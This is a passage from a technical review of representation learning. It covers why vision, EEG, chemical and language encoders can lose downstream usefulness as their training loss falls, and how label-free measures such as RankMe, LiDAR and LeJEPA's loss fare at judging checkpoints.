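To calculate it, they group patch vectors with k-means clustering and use the clusters in place of classes. $M_{\text{inter}}$ is the average distance from a patch vector to the nearest centre of another cluster, $M_{\text{intra}}$ measures the spread within clusters, and $M_{\text{dim}}$ estimates how many dimensions the vectors use. The weight $\lambda$ puts the terms on a similar scale. K-means assigns every vector to its nearest centre, so a simpler measure, the share of vectors that lie nearest to their own cluster's centre, would always be 100%.

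The team compared the measure with segmentation scores using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings of the checkpoints agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The average $\tau$ was 0.57. Measures of dimension alone, which suit whole-image tasks better, did much worse. But for DINO, one of the methods with the largest declines, $\tau$ was between 0.00 and 0.15 on three of the four datasets, so the measure hardly tracked its segmentation scores there.

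It was still useful for choosing checkpoints, raising segmentation scores by an average of 3.0 points over the final checkpoint. Choosing with labels raised them by 3.6 points, while choosing by training loss lowered them by 1.0. Without MoCo v3, the average gain of 3.0 falls to about 2.0, and nine of the sixteen methods gained less than one point. The procedure also returns up to three candidates, so the user may still have to choose among them.

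Dai and colleagues also trained encoders to increase the measure directly. This raised DINO's score on Pascal VOC from 56.6 to 57.8 and MoCo v3's from 49.1 to 52.1. When they trained MoCo v3 on the separability terms without the dimension term, it collapsed. An encoder can evidently produce tight, well-separated clusters and still be useless, so the measure is safer for choosing between checkpoints than for training.

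### Other explanations of the decline

According to Su (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction*, information about the whole image spreads into patches where it doesn't belong because attention lets every patch exchange information with every other. Su replaced the attention function with one that can set weak connections to exactly zero. This raised a small DINO encoder's Pascal VOC score from 42.80 to 48.78 and its ImageNet accuracy slightly, from 69.50% to 70.06%. The evidence comes from a single small design and one fairly short training schedule. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) improves dense features with a related approach, processing the class token and the patches differently inside the network.

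Dai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CODI*, offer nearly the opposite diagnosis, that many patches get too little information about the whole image. The class token gathers information from patches in unequal shares. If patch $i$ has share $\pi_i$ and contributes the vector $v_i$, the DINO loss acts on that vector through the gradient

$$\nabla_{v_i}L=\pi_i\,g,$$

where $g$ is the same for every patch. A cat's eyes may have a large share and its back almost none, so this route barely trains the vectors for the back. Segmentation errors were indeed more common on patches with low shares.

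Their method therefore mixes 10% of the teacher's class-token probabilities into the iBOT target for every hidden patch. They compared it with Gram anchoring on a small encoder.

| Training | ImageNet, nearest neighbours | Pascal VOC segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, final checkpoint | 76.9% | 68.3 |
| DINOv2, best checkpoint for segmentation | 75.9% | 69.4 |
| DINOv2 with Gram anchoring | 76.7% | 70.2 |
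| CODI | 77.1% | 73.1 |

Closeness to the whole-image vector does not seem to be harmful in itself, since CODI increased it without making segmentation worse. CODI pulled patches of the same class together more than patches of different classes. Segmentation seems to depend on whether patches that show different things keep different vectors. The amount of mixing also matters, since the segmentation score fell to 60.5 at 50% mixing. In shorter runs, the score was 61.4 with no mixing, 62.1 with class-token probabilities from an unrelated photograph, and 65.2 with those from the right photograph, so most of the gain came from the content of the added information.

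### What the patch loss preserves

Patch vectors can score highly on segmentation without keeping every kind of local information. Two overlapping dogs have the same label in a segmentation test, but software tracking one of them through a video has to tell them apart. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained encoders of four sizes on ImageNet with the DINO loss, with and without iBOT, and measured two further properties of the encoders' patch vectors.

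One test measures appearance by checking how well a linear model can predict a patch's colours, edge directions, texture and other pixel statistics from its vector. For the other test, which measures correspondence, the researchers cut out about a tenth of a photograph, enlarge it, and check how often the closest match for each of its patches lies in the right part of the original. The table shows the changes, in points, that came with adding iBOT.

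| Encoder | Pascal VOC segmentation | Tracking objects in video | Patches matched to the right region | Appearance in the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +2.9 | −0.8 | −11.8 | Little change overall |
| Base | +2.3 | −6.3 | −16.9 | Little change overall |
| Large | +7.7 | +0.2 | +3.3 | Worse on all six measures |
| Huge | +9.1 | +0.4 | +4.0 | Worse on all six measures |

iBOT improved segmentation at every size, but its cost changed with size. The two smaller encoders became worse at matching patches, while the two larger ones lost appearance information that a linear model could read. Anyone looking only at segmentation would have missed both losses.

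Encoder size may not be the only reason for the difference, because the larger encoders also trained with a different regularisation setting, and the largest with smaller batches. Weng and colleagues ran each configuration once, so changes of a few tenths, such as the gains in tracking, may be noise. A non-linear model might recover some of the appearance information that the linear model missed.

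They then added Gram anchoring late in training. In the Base encoder, the proportion of patches matched to the right region rose from 24.8% to 30.1% when the anchor came from the same run, and to 40.8% when it came from the run without iBOT. The latter is close to the roughly 42% reached by the encoder trained without iBOT.

With the Large encoder, by contrast, an anchor from the same run improved segmentation but worsened tracking and hardly changed the appearance measures. An anchor from the run without iBOT improved all six appearance measures, though not to the levels reached without iBOT, and worsened patch matching. This is probably because anchoring preserves only the similarities the anchor already has. It also compares patches within one view of an image, whereas the matching test compares patches across two views.

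### A failing proxy or a trade-off

During the DINOv3 run, the encoder became better at classification but worse at segmentation. Both are legitimate goals, and the classification gains were real, but most of the segmentation loss was not necessary to achieve them. Gram anchoring recovered far more segmentation quality than it lost in classification, while CODI and Su's change to attention improved both. The run was therefore not a trade-off in the strict sense, where no available encoder does better at one task without doing worse at the other.

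The decline in segmentation is better described as a proxy failure. Training loss and ImageNet accuracy both improved with longer training, but neither was a good guide to the quality of the patch vectors. ImageNet accuracy was a sound measure of one part of the intended goal, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a measure of the whole goal.

The results of Weng and colleagues are stronger evidence of a real trade-off. Labelling pixels is easier when all dog patches have similar features, but tracking is easier when the features of two dogs differ. These aims are partly compatible, because a vector can record "dog" in some coordinates and the individual animal in others. A linear classifier for segmentation can ignore the coordinates it doesn't need, but the tracking test compares whole vectors directly, so two dogs look more alike when more of the vector describes their class. Weng and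 colleagues tried only one weight for the iBOT loss, and they do not claim that the declines they found are unavoidable. Until somebody varies that weight, or trains with targets that also preserve appearance and correspondence, we can't tell how much of the conflict is inherent in the tasks and how much comes from this particular loss.

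## Judging an encoder without labels

The segmentation scores that revealed the decline in DINOv3's dense features were computed on labelled photographs. Someone with only unlabelled data needs another way to decide when to stop training and which encoder to keep. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) point out in *RankMe* that researchers had tuned every existing joint-embedding method by checking accuracy on labels, so labels influenced those encoders even though the training losses never used them.

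Further training without labels can make an encoder better or worse. In *DIET-CP*, Rodas, Montesino and colleagues (2025) continued training DINOv3 on at most 1,000 unlabelled images from each of several new datasets. Its average linear-probe score on nine sets of medical images rose from 74.8 to 79.2, but its score on photographs of aircraft fell from 61.0 to 48.6. They leave finding a way to predict, without labels, whether the training will help or harm to future work.

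### Accuracy on the pretext task

The obvious way to judge an encoder without labels is to use the score that training already produces. In *Revisiting Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, Kolesnikov, Zhai and Beyer (2019) tested this measure on three pretext tasks, including predicting how far a photograph has been rotated and reordering shuffled tiles. They trained six network designs of various widths on ImageNet and compared pretext-task accuracy with linear-probe accuracy.

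Among networks of the same design, those that did better on the pretext task also tended to have better representations, but this did not hold across designs. The widest version of VGG19, an older design, was the best of all at predicting rotations, but its probe accuracy was only 22.7%, compared with 53.7% for the widest RevNet50. Both designs reach about 75% when trained with labels, so the gap is not explained by VGG19 being a weak network in general.

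VGG19's middle layers gave better results than its last layers, probably because the last layers specialise in the pretext task and discard more general features. A RevNet's blocks are invertible, so its later layers can't lose information in this way. Kolesnikov and colleagues concluded that pretext accuracy isn't a reliable way to choose an architecture and that other label-free methods were needed.

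### RankMe and α-ReQ

Most later proposals measure the representation instead of the task. An encoder whose vectors have collapsed into a few dimensions is usually a poor one, so RankMe estimates how many dimensions the vectors use. The calculation starts with a matrix that has one row for each image's vector. Its singular values $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$ measure how far the vectors extend along a set of perpendicular directions. Apart from a tiny constant for numerical stability,

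$$\text{RankMe}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

RankMe is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values, each taken as a share of their sum. If the singular values are 4, 2, 1 and 1, their shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits, and RankMe is $2^{1.75}\approx3.4$. Four equal values would give 4, and a single non-zero value would give 1. RankMe changes smoothly with the singular values, whereas the ordinary rank counts the non-zero ones, so rounding errors alone can change it.

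The argument for preferring a high rank is that a linear probe can't add dimensions, so some error remains if the correct answers vary in more directions than the representation does. This argument applies only to the data used to fit the probe, and it gives no reason to expect further gain once the rank exceeds the number of classes. Garrido and colleagues therefore used experiments on 110 models, trained with five methods, to check that the relationship extends to new images and new datasets.

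Choosing each training setting by the highest RankMe lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average, compared with choosing it by labels. On iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals, RankMe did better than ImageNet labels. Choosing one VICReg setting by RankMe gave 36.9% accuracy, while choosing it by ImageNet accuracy gave 35.6%.

Garrido and colleagues warn that a high rank is necessary but not sufficient, and that RankMe should only compare runs of one method. For example, in the nature reserve, one encoder might give each of the 512 cameras its own coordinate, and another might do the same for each of the 32 combinations of species and health. The ecologists would prefer the second encoder, but its RankMe is only 32, while the first has a RankMe of 512.

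An earlier measure, α-ReQ, is based on how quickly the variance falls from one direction to the next. It fits the curve $\lambda_i\propto i^{-\alpha}$ to the variances $\lambda_i$, in decreasing order, and treats an $\alpha$ of 1 as ideal. At that value, the second direction has half the variance of the first, and the third direction has one third of it. Selecting settings with α-ReQ often worked about as well as with RankMe but sometimes failed badly. When α-ReQ was used to select VICReg's learning rate, accuracy after the projector was 36.2%, compared with 59.7% using RankMe or labels.

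RankMe and α-ReQ do less well on a more varied collection of models. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) reports correlations with accuracy of 0.26 to 0.47 for RankMe on seven image datasets. On the four general datasets among them, α-ReQ's correlations ranged from −0.35 to 0.12. Intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the vectors locally, had a stronger relationship with accuracy on six of the seven datasets, and its correlations across all seven ranged from −0.37 to −0.69. Better models tended to have a lower intrinsic dimension but a higher rank. Both can be true of the same model because a curved line can pass through many dimensions while a single coordinate is enough to locate any point on it.

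### LiDAR

The main weakness of these measures is that rescaling can change them without changing the information the encoder captures. Rescaling the coordinates so that singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 1 become equal raises RankMe from 3.4 to 4, although any linear classifier could undo the change. *LiDAR* (Thilak, Huang and colleagues, 2023) therefore counts only directions that help to tell images apart across different views.

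LiDAR treats each image as a class and its altered views as the members of that class. Let $\Sigma_b$ describe how the average vectors of different images vary, and $\Sigma_w$ how the views of one image vary around their average. LiDAR calculates

$$\Sigma_w^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_b\,\Sigma_w^{-1/2}$$

and applies the RankMe formula to the eigenvalues of this matrix. Suppose that one coordinate differs between images but hardly between views, while another contains only random noise. The first gets a large eigenvalue and the second almost none, so LiDAR is close to 1. RankMe could be close to 2. Apart from a small constant added to $\Sigma_w$, rescaling the coordinates makes no difference to LiDAR.

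Thilak and colleagues trained encoders with many settings, then ranked them by each measure and by linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet. The table gives the agreement between each measure's ranking and the accuracy ranking as Kendall's $\tau$. Like I-JEPA, data2vec hides parts of the input and predicts their representations.

| Training method | RankMe | RankMe on altered images | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
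| I-JEPA, settings varied systematically | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| I-JEPA, settings drawn at random | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VICReg | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

LiDAR was usually the best measure, but part of its advantage came from using altered images. When settings were chosen at random, it did worse than RankMe when both used altered images. In some tests of VICReg, it also correlated negatively with accuracy when it was calculated from the larger vectors after the projector. Its value depends on how a method makes its views, so it is difficult to compare across methods.

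In the same experiments, RankMe rose quickly during I-JEPA runs and then fell. Accuracy peaked far from the point of highest rank, so stopping training there would have missed the most accurate checkpoint. LiDAR rose more steadily and followed accuracy much better.

### LeJEPA's training loss

Balestriero and LeCun argue that LeJEPA doesn't need a separate measure because its training loss is informative. They compared the loss with linear-probe accuracy using Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the results. Lower losses went with higher accuracy, and the correlation was about 85%. Dividing the loss by $\lambda^{0.4}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the term that spreads out the vectors, raised the correlation to nearly 99%.

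The division is needed because the loss depends on the weight $\lambda$ as well as on the encoder. Suppose that two encoders both have a spreading term of 10 and an agreement term of 0.5. The loss is 0.69 for the first, with $\lambda=0.02$, and 0.98 for the second, with $\lambda=0.05$, so the second wrongly appears worse. After the division, the two values are 3.3 and 3.2.

The test covered several datasets and network designs, with runs that differed in learning rate, weight decay, training length and $\lambda$. It measured whether the loss could rank separate training configurations by the accuracy of a linear classifier on the frozen encoder. It did not track whether a single encoder's accuracy kept improving as its loss fell. The exponent 0.4 also came from comparing the loss with labelled results, although one value worked well across datasets.

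### A test with known answers

For natural photographs, nobody knows everything an encoder should learn. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, avoided this problem by simulating images of particle showers in a detector from three known numbers: an energy and two coordinates that set the shower's shape. The simulator then scattered 100 random points in each of an image's four layers, which made the images grainy. The two views in a training pair had the same energy and shape and differed only in these points, so an encoder could keep all three numbers and still represent both views identically.

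Kakati trained small vision transformers with a simplified version of LeJEPA for 300 epochs, using 64,000 newly generated pairs in each. At regular intervals he froze the encoder and fitted a linear model to recover the three numbers from its vectors. He called the average $R^2$ on separate images *readability*. It is 1 if the recovery is perfect and 0 if it is no better than always guessing each number's average. He counted a run as declining if its final readability was at least 0.07 below its peak.

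In nine of ten runs with the default settings, readability rose, then dropped sharply and never returned to its peak. Across a larger group of 28 declining runs, the median peak was 0.97 and the median final value was 0.77. The training images were always new, so overfitting to a fixed set of images can't explain the drop. Meanwhile, the training loss kept falling. In all 13 declining runs that Kakati examined in detail, RankMe was higher at the end of training than at a checkpoint before the drop. Two kinds of non-linear probe also showed the decline.

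He tracked eleven label-free signals, including the loss, RankMe, LiDAR and α-ReQ. After the drop, declining runs consistently scored better on eight of them than runs that had not declined, and consistently scored worse only on α-ReQ. When he chose checkpoints by lowest loss or highest RankMe, the chosen checkpoint was always at or after the start of the drop. The same was true of LiDAR in all but one run. Each of these three methods lost a median of 0.21 in readability, the same as keeping the final checkpoint. Using α-ReQ led to earlier checkpoints, which improved readability in declining runs but slightly reduced it in the others.

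A signal could still be useful if it changed abruptly when the encoder did. Kakati applied three standard methods for detecting such changes. The best combinations, picked with hindsight, raised an alarm within ten epochs of the decline's start in 9 of 26 cases, and they also raised false alarms.

A version of LiDAR in which Kakati mistakenly grouped images with the same energy but different shapes did far better. With suitable detection methods, it caught 23 to 25 of the 26 declines with at most one false alarm. Building those groups requires knowing the factors in advance, which is impossible in ordinary training. Its score also rose during the decline, so anyone using it to measure quality would have mistaken the decline for an improvement.

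### What caused the decline

Each encoder had lost one combination of energy and the two shape coordinates, while other combinations stayed readable. The lost combination was nearly the same in 55 of the 56 declines that Kakati found across all his experiments. Effective rank can miss such a loss because it measures how evenly vectors spread, regardless of what they encode. RankMe also doesn't subtract the average vector, and the average became less dominant during these runs, which raised the score. This explains only part of the increase, since the rank still rose in 11 of the 13 runs after he subtracted the average.

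Changes to training affected how often the decline occurred.

| Training | Runs | Declines |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 10 | 9 |
| Spreading term at LeJEPA's recommended weight | 10 | 3 |
| No weight decay | 3 | 1 |
| Constant learning rate | 3 | 2 |
| Shape partly redrawn between views, 1,000 epochs | 6 | 0 |
| Masked autoencoder | 10 | 0 |

The masked autoencoders trained on images from the same generator for as long as the default encoders, and all ten ended at their peak readability. Training on these images therefore doesn't always make an encoder's readability decline. Making the two views' shapes slightly different also prevented the decline, both in 300-epoch runs and in the longer runs in the table.

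Kakati suggests feature suppression as a possible cause, though here it would have to remove a feature that the encoder had already learned. In line with this, the lost combination was among those on which the two views agreed least, both in an untrained encoder and in one run shortly before its drop. It was also harder to read than most combinations in the untrained encoder. But energy had little weight in the combination that was hardest to read there, and substantial weight in the lost one. Optimiser instability is another possible cause. The table shows only that the drop does not require weight decay or a changing learning rate.

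Kakati cites a theorem by Klindt and colleagues that is relevant to the effect of changing the views. Under this theorem, LeJEPA's best solution recovers Gaussian factors when the two views' factors are related but not identical. When the factors are identical, an encoder that recovers them scores no better on the objective than one that scrambles them. Similarly, the invertible encoders of Tschannen and colleagues could keep all the information in a form that a linear probe couldn't use. However, the theorem describes the best solution, not how an encoder changes during training, so it doesn't explain the sudden drop.

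The evidence comes from one image generator, encoders with at most a few million weights, and two views per image, where LeJEPA recommends ten. SimCLR failed to learn on these images, so the experiment can't be used to assess contrastive training. The encoder may still represent the lost combination in a form that none of the probes could read. The result is a clear counterexample to the idea that an encoder must be improving if its signals are, but it doesn't show how common such declines are on photographs.

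### Brain signals and molecules

Evidence from two other fields makes it less likely that the problem is limited to simulated particle showers. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) describes encoders that learn by predicting codes for hidden parts of electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. In one run, the pretraining loss fell from 6.214 at epoch 29 to 6.079 at epoch 49, while average accuracy after fine-tuning on 23 tasks fell from 59.05% to 57.07%.

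The researchers chose epoch 29 because it had the highest fine-tuning score, and that choice probably exaggerates the fall somewhat. But a second model's score also dropped by about two points as its loss improved, with declines on 16 of the 23 tasks. A third model was tested with its encoder frozen, and its probe accuracy fell from 52.98% to 51.71% while its loss fell from 8.322 to 7.949. Fine-tuning, which can reorganise an encoder's features, therefore doesn't seem to be the cause.

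Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained encoders to predict hidden symbols in molecules written as strings. The loss fell when they separately increased the model's size, the amount of data and the length of training. They then tested the encoders on 36 tasks, such as predicting a molecule's quantum properties.

Larger models had a lower loss and usually did better on the tasks. But as training continued over four passes through the data, fine-tuned performance soon stopped improving, and linear-probe performance tended to get worse. On 26 of the 36 tasks, a lower loss went with worse linear-probe performance. Performance peaked before the end of the first pass.

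The loss fell on the molecules in the later tasks too, so the encoders were getting better at predicting hidden symbols in those molecules while their features became less useful to a linear probe. The unfamiliarity of the molecules therefore does not adequately explain the decline. Sagawa and Kojima also tried two other predictors, one based on the curvature of the loss and one on the directions of its gradients, but neither predicted performance reliably.

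### From comparing models to stopping or training them

A measure can order finished models correctly and still be a poor guide to which checkpoint to keep from each training run. Suppose three runs end with effective ranks of 20, 40 and 60 and accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70%. Effective rank puts the runs in the right order. But if effective rank rose by 5 and accuracy fell by 3 points near the end of each run, keeping the checkpoint with the highest effective rank would mean keeping a less accurate encoder than an earlier checkpoint in all three runs.

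A measure can work for comparing training settings but not for choosing when to stop a run, because different things vary in the two comparisons. Bad settings often cause partial collapse, which rank measures detect well, so these measures can separate good settings from bad ones. Late in a healthy run, collapse may no longer be the problem, and accuracy may depend on which features the encoder keeps. A measure that improves steadily during training is also useless for deciding when to stop, because the latest checkpoint always scores best.

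Some label-free measures help compare checkpoints within a training run. LiDAR followed accuracy during I-JEPA training, and checkpoints selected using Dai and colleagues' measure of dense features were better on average than the final ones. But it is hard to know beforehand whether a measure will work for a new method and dataset, even if it correlates strongly with performance across training settings.

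Training on a measure is even riskier, because the optimiser can raise it in ways not seen in the models used to validate it. An encoder could raise its RankMe score merely by rescaling its coordinates. Rescaling would not raise its LiDAR score, but the reserve's encoder could raise that score by recording which camera took the image, since the tint is the same in both crops. A measure also stops distinguishing between encoders once training has pushed it to its limit. LeJEPA's loss already spreads out the projector's outputs, and in Kakati's 13 runs the median RankMe of those outputs was above 15.9 out of a possible 16 both before and after the decline.

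Sagawa and Kojima recommend testing candidate checkpoints on a small labelled sample from the intended task. This takes much less labelling than a whole training set would, and it would have detected the declines in the EEG and chemical models. However, somebody must know at least one of the later tasks, and the test can miss a decline on the others. For example, ImageNet accuracy did not reveal the decline in DINOv3's dense features.

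## Does lower next-token loss mean a more useful language model

The encoders for brain signals and molecules became less useful while their pretraining loss kept falling. Language model developers also use pretraining loss, in their case next-token loss, to compare designs, choose settings and decide how long to train. Models with lower loss are usually more capable. The exceptions mostly appear when developers fine-tune the model afterwards or compare models with similar losses.

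### Cross-entropy and perplexity

Cross-entropy is the next-token loss averaged over tokens. Suppose a model reads "the fox crossed the road", treats each word as one token, and gives the words these probabilities:

| | the | fox | crossed | the | road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/8 | 1/64 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Loss in bits | 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The losses add up to 16 bits, so the cross-entropy is 3.2 bits per token. The corresponding perplexity is $2^{3.2}\approx 9.2$, which means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among about nine equally likely words. Because models split text into tokens differently, researchers may compare them in bits per byte, which is the total loss divided by the number of bytes in the text.

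No model can bring the loss down to zero, because text is not fully predictable. If $p$ is the true distribution of the next token after some text and $q$ is the model's, the expected loss is

$$H(p)+D(p\,\|\,q).$$

If texts that begin "the fox crossed the" go on with "road" half the time and "field" half the time, even a perfect model loses 1 bit at that point. Training can reduce only the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities are exactly right. (A text that is probable in this sense need not be good or true.)

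### What an average over tokens can hide

Suppose a page of 1,000 tokens contains one sum whose answer is a single token. One model gives the right answer a probability of 1/2, so its loss on that token is 1 bit. Another gives it 1/256, a loss of 8 bits, but its loss is 0.01 bits lower on each of the other 999 tokens. The second model's total loss is 2.99 bits lower, so it has the better cross-entropy even though it nearly always gets the sum wrong.

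Researchers can avoid this by measuring the loss only on the correct answer to a test question, given the question. But this loss can fall without accuracy improving. If the probability of the right answer rises from 1% to 5% while that of a wrong answer rises from 2% to 10%, the loss on the right answer falls by 2.3 bits, but a multiple-choice test marks the model wrong both times. In *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025), models of one design never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, although their loss on the right answers fell predictably.

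### Equal loss and equal capability

A lower average could hide worse answers, but in ordinary training the two tend to improve together. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used more than 6,000 checkpoints to find out what determines the relationship between loss on general text and loss on test answers. For models trained on the same data, the relationship followed a curve of the form

$$L_{\text{test}}\approx K\,(L_{\text{text}}-E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa}+E_{\text{test}},$$

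where the two $E$ terms are estimates of the lowest losses that models trained on that data can reach, and $K$ and $\kappa$ come from fitting the curve. They then changed one thing at a time and checked whether the new models fell on the old curve. Model size, the length of text a model reads at once and the optimiser settings they tried made almost no difference. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve a long way.

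Even a very different architecture had little effect. Llama is a transformer, the usual design for language models, and compares every token with earlier ones. Mamba instead carries forward a running summary of the text. The table compares models with about 420 million weights, each trained on about 8 billion tokens.

| Pretraining data | Design | Loss on that data | Average loss on test answers |
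|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 4.04 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Mamba | 3.17 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 4.78 |
| The Pile (mixed sources) | Mamba | 2.75 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 4.68 |

The match is close but not exact. The two FineWeb-Edu models had the same loss on FineWeb-Edu, but losses of 5.27 and 5.73 on an easier set of science questions. The Pile models had the lowest loss on their own data but not on the test answers, so a developer can't choose between datasets by comparing each model's loss on its own training data.

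Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found a similar regularity when they deliberately limited the supply of fresh text. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million weights on parts of one corpus. Some models went through each document once, some went through the documents repeatedly, and others also trained on paraphrases that another language model had written. When average accuracy on five benchmarks was plotted against loss on held-out documents from the corpus, all the runs fell on a single curve, whatever the model's size and whether its extra tokens were repeats or paraphrases. The same was true of the loss on correct answers to mathematics, programming and trivia questions, which the models were too small to answer reliably.

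Qin and colleagues conclude that validation loss is enough to judge a model's capability, regardless of training setting. That goes somewhat beyond their evidence, since averaging over benchmarks can hide differences on single tasks, and they did not fine-tune the models. Min (2026) adds a little more support in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*. Changes to the training procedure for repeated data, such as packing the documents into new sequences on every pass, lowered the validation loss of models with up to 1.5 billion weights. They also lowered the loss on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages.

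### Predicting a task from the loss

Two models with the same loss may perform equally well on a task even if nobody could have predicted how well. Developers would like to predict task performance so that they can test an idea on small models and extrapolate to large ones. This is easier when accuracy is a linear function of some simple transformation of the loss.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Accuracy improved smoothly and predictably as next-token loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, accuracy declined, rose and fell, jumped suddenly after a long flat stretch, varied too much to extrapolate, or showed no trend.

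The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama followed the same line relating loss to accuracy when loss was measured on C4. The C4 models looked much better at a given loss when it was measured on program code, probably because RedPajama contains more code, which lowers its models' loss on code without making them better at finishing passages. On a test of answering questions in conversation, measuring loss on code instead of C4 reversed which training corpus looked better.

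Some of the irregularity comes from the experiments rather than from the models. On a common-sense test, accuracy rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean trend for another group, which used a different number of answer choices. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the second group saw no trend because their models covered too narrow a range of losses. The 39% figure therefore applies to one collection of models and tests, and it does not mean that the other 61% of tasks failed to benefit from lower loss.

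It is also compatible with the findings of Mayilvahanan and colleagues. If a task stays at chance until the loss reaches 2.5 and then improves rapidly, nobody can predict the improvement from models with a loss of 3, but two models with a loss of 2.4 may still perform alike. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) accept both results, call the second the "perplexity-capability correspondence", and rely on it to compare designs by loss when the data are fixed.

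### The same loss with different transfer

An older experiment shows that loss can fail to predict a model's usefulness even when the data and architecture are the same. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. Their text came from a small artificial grammar, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They then fitted linear probes for two tasks about the grammatical structure of sentences.

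| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to harm later tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table of correct probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table represents each sentence by the exact probabilities for its hidden words. No model can have a lower loss, but the table's representation was the least useful of the three. This is because, as Saunshi and colleagues argued for contrastive encoders, many networks reach the same loss, and the training procedure determines which one we get. Normal training happened to find networks with more useful representations. At almost the same loss, larger models also transferred better than smaller ones, by 2 to 7 percentage points.

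Liu and colleagues traced these differences to flatness: a network is flat if small changes to its weights hardly raise its loss. In another comparison at equal loss, the normally trained model was more than twice as flat as the sabotaged one and 5.5 points more accurate. Liu and colleagues also proved that, once the loss has reached its minimum, random variation between batches tends to move a network towards flatter solutions. Consistent with this, accuracy kept rising after the loss had stopped falling.

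These results came from models at or near the minimum loss on artificial or simplified text. Models trained on real text do not get that close to the minimum, and nobody normally trains a model to be bad at later tasks. The experiment proves that equal loss does not guarantee equal usefulness, but on its own it gives little reason to expect large differences in practice.

### Settings that lower the loss and hurt fine-tuning

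More recent experiments found differences with ordinary settings. One of these is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\gamma\lambda\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is a weight, $\gamma$ the learning rate (the size of the training steps) and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. Many developers use $\lambda=0.1$. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models with various strengths and then fine-tuned each on six kinds of reasoning task.

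| Model | Tokens per weight | Decay with the lowest loss | Decay with the best fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, the best weight decay for fine-tuning was stronger than the one that gave the lowest loss. In the largest model the two were the same, but with only one model of that size we can't tell whether the gap closes as models grow. Han and colleagues tested a limited set of values, so the true optimum may lie between them. They suggest that stronger decay helps because it makes classes easier to separate linearly and reduces overfitting to the pretraining text.

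The learning rate itself gives a clearer example, at a larger size. Developers usually lower it towards the end of pretraining because this reduces the loss, but Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) kept it constant in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. The table gives the difference between their models' results and the best result from any of the usual schedules.

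| Model size | Pretraining loss | Average task score before fine-tuning | Average task score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | +0.071 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion weights | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |

The models with a constant learning rate were worse on both measures that developers would normally check at the end of pretraining, but slightly better after fine-tuning. Yano and colleagues tried a wide range of fine-tuning learning rates for each model, so a poor choice of rate is unlikely to explain the reversal. A gain of 0.3 points could easily be noise, but the constant rate also did better in a run of 2 trillion tokens and when they added an intermediate stage of training on selected data, where the gain was 0.8 points for the smaller model and 1.1 for the larger.

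### OLMo-1B at 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens

The best-known case concerns the length of pretraining. A common guideline is about 20 tokens per weight, which makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing. Developers often go far beyond this because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large one. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tested whether the extra training still helps after fine-tuning.

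Springer and colleagues used OLMo-1B, a model with a billion weights whose developers had published checkpoints from throughout its training. The base model, before any fine-tuning, kept improving until training ended at 3 trillion tokens. They then instruction-tuned several checkpoints, which means training them further on examples of requests and suitable responses. For each checkpoint, they tried several learning rates and kept the one that gave the best instruction following.

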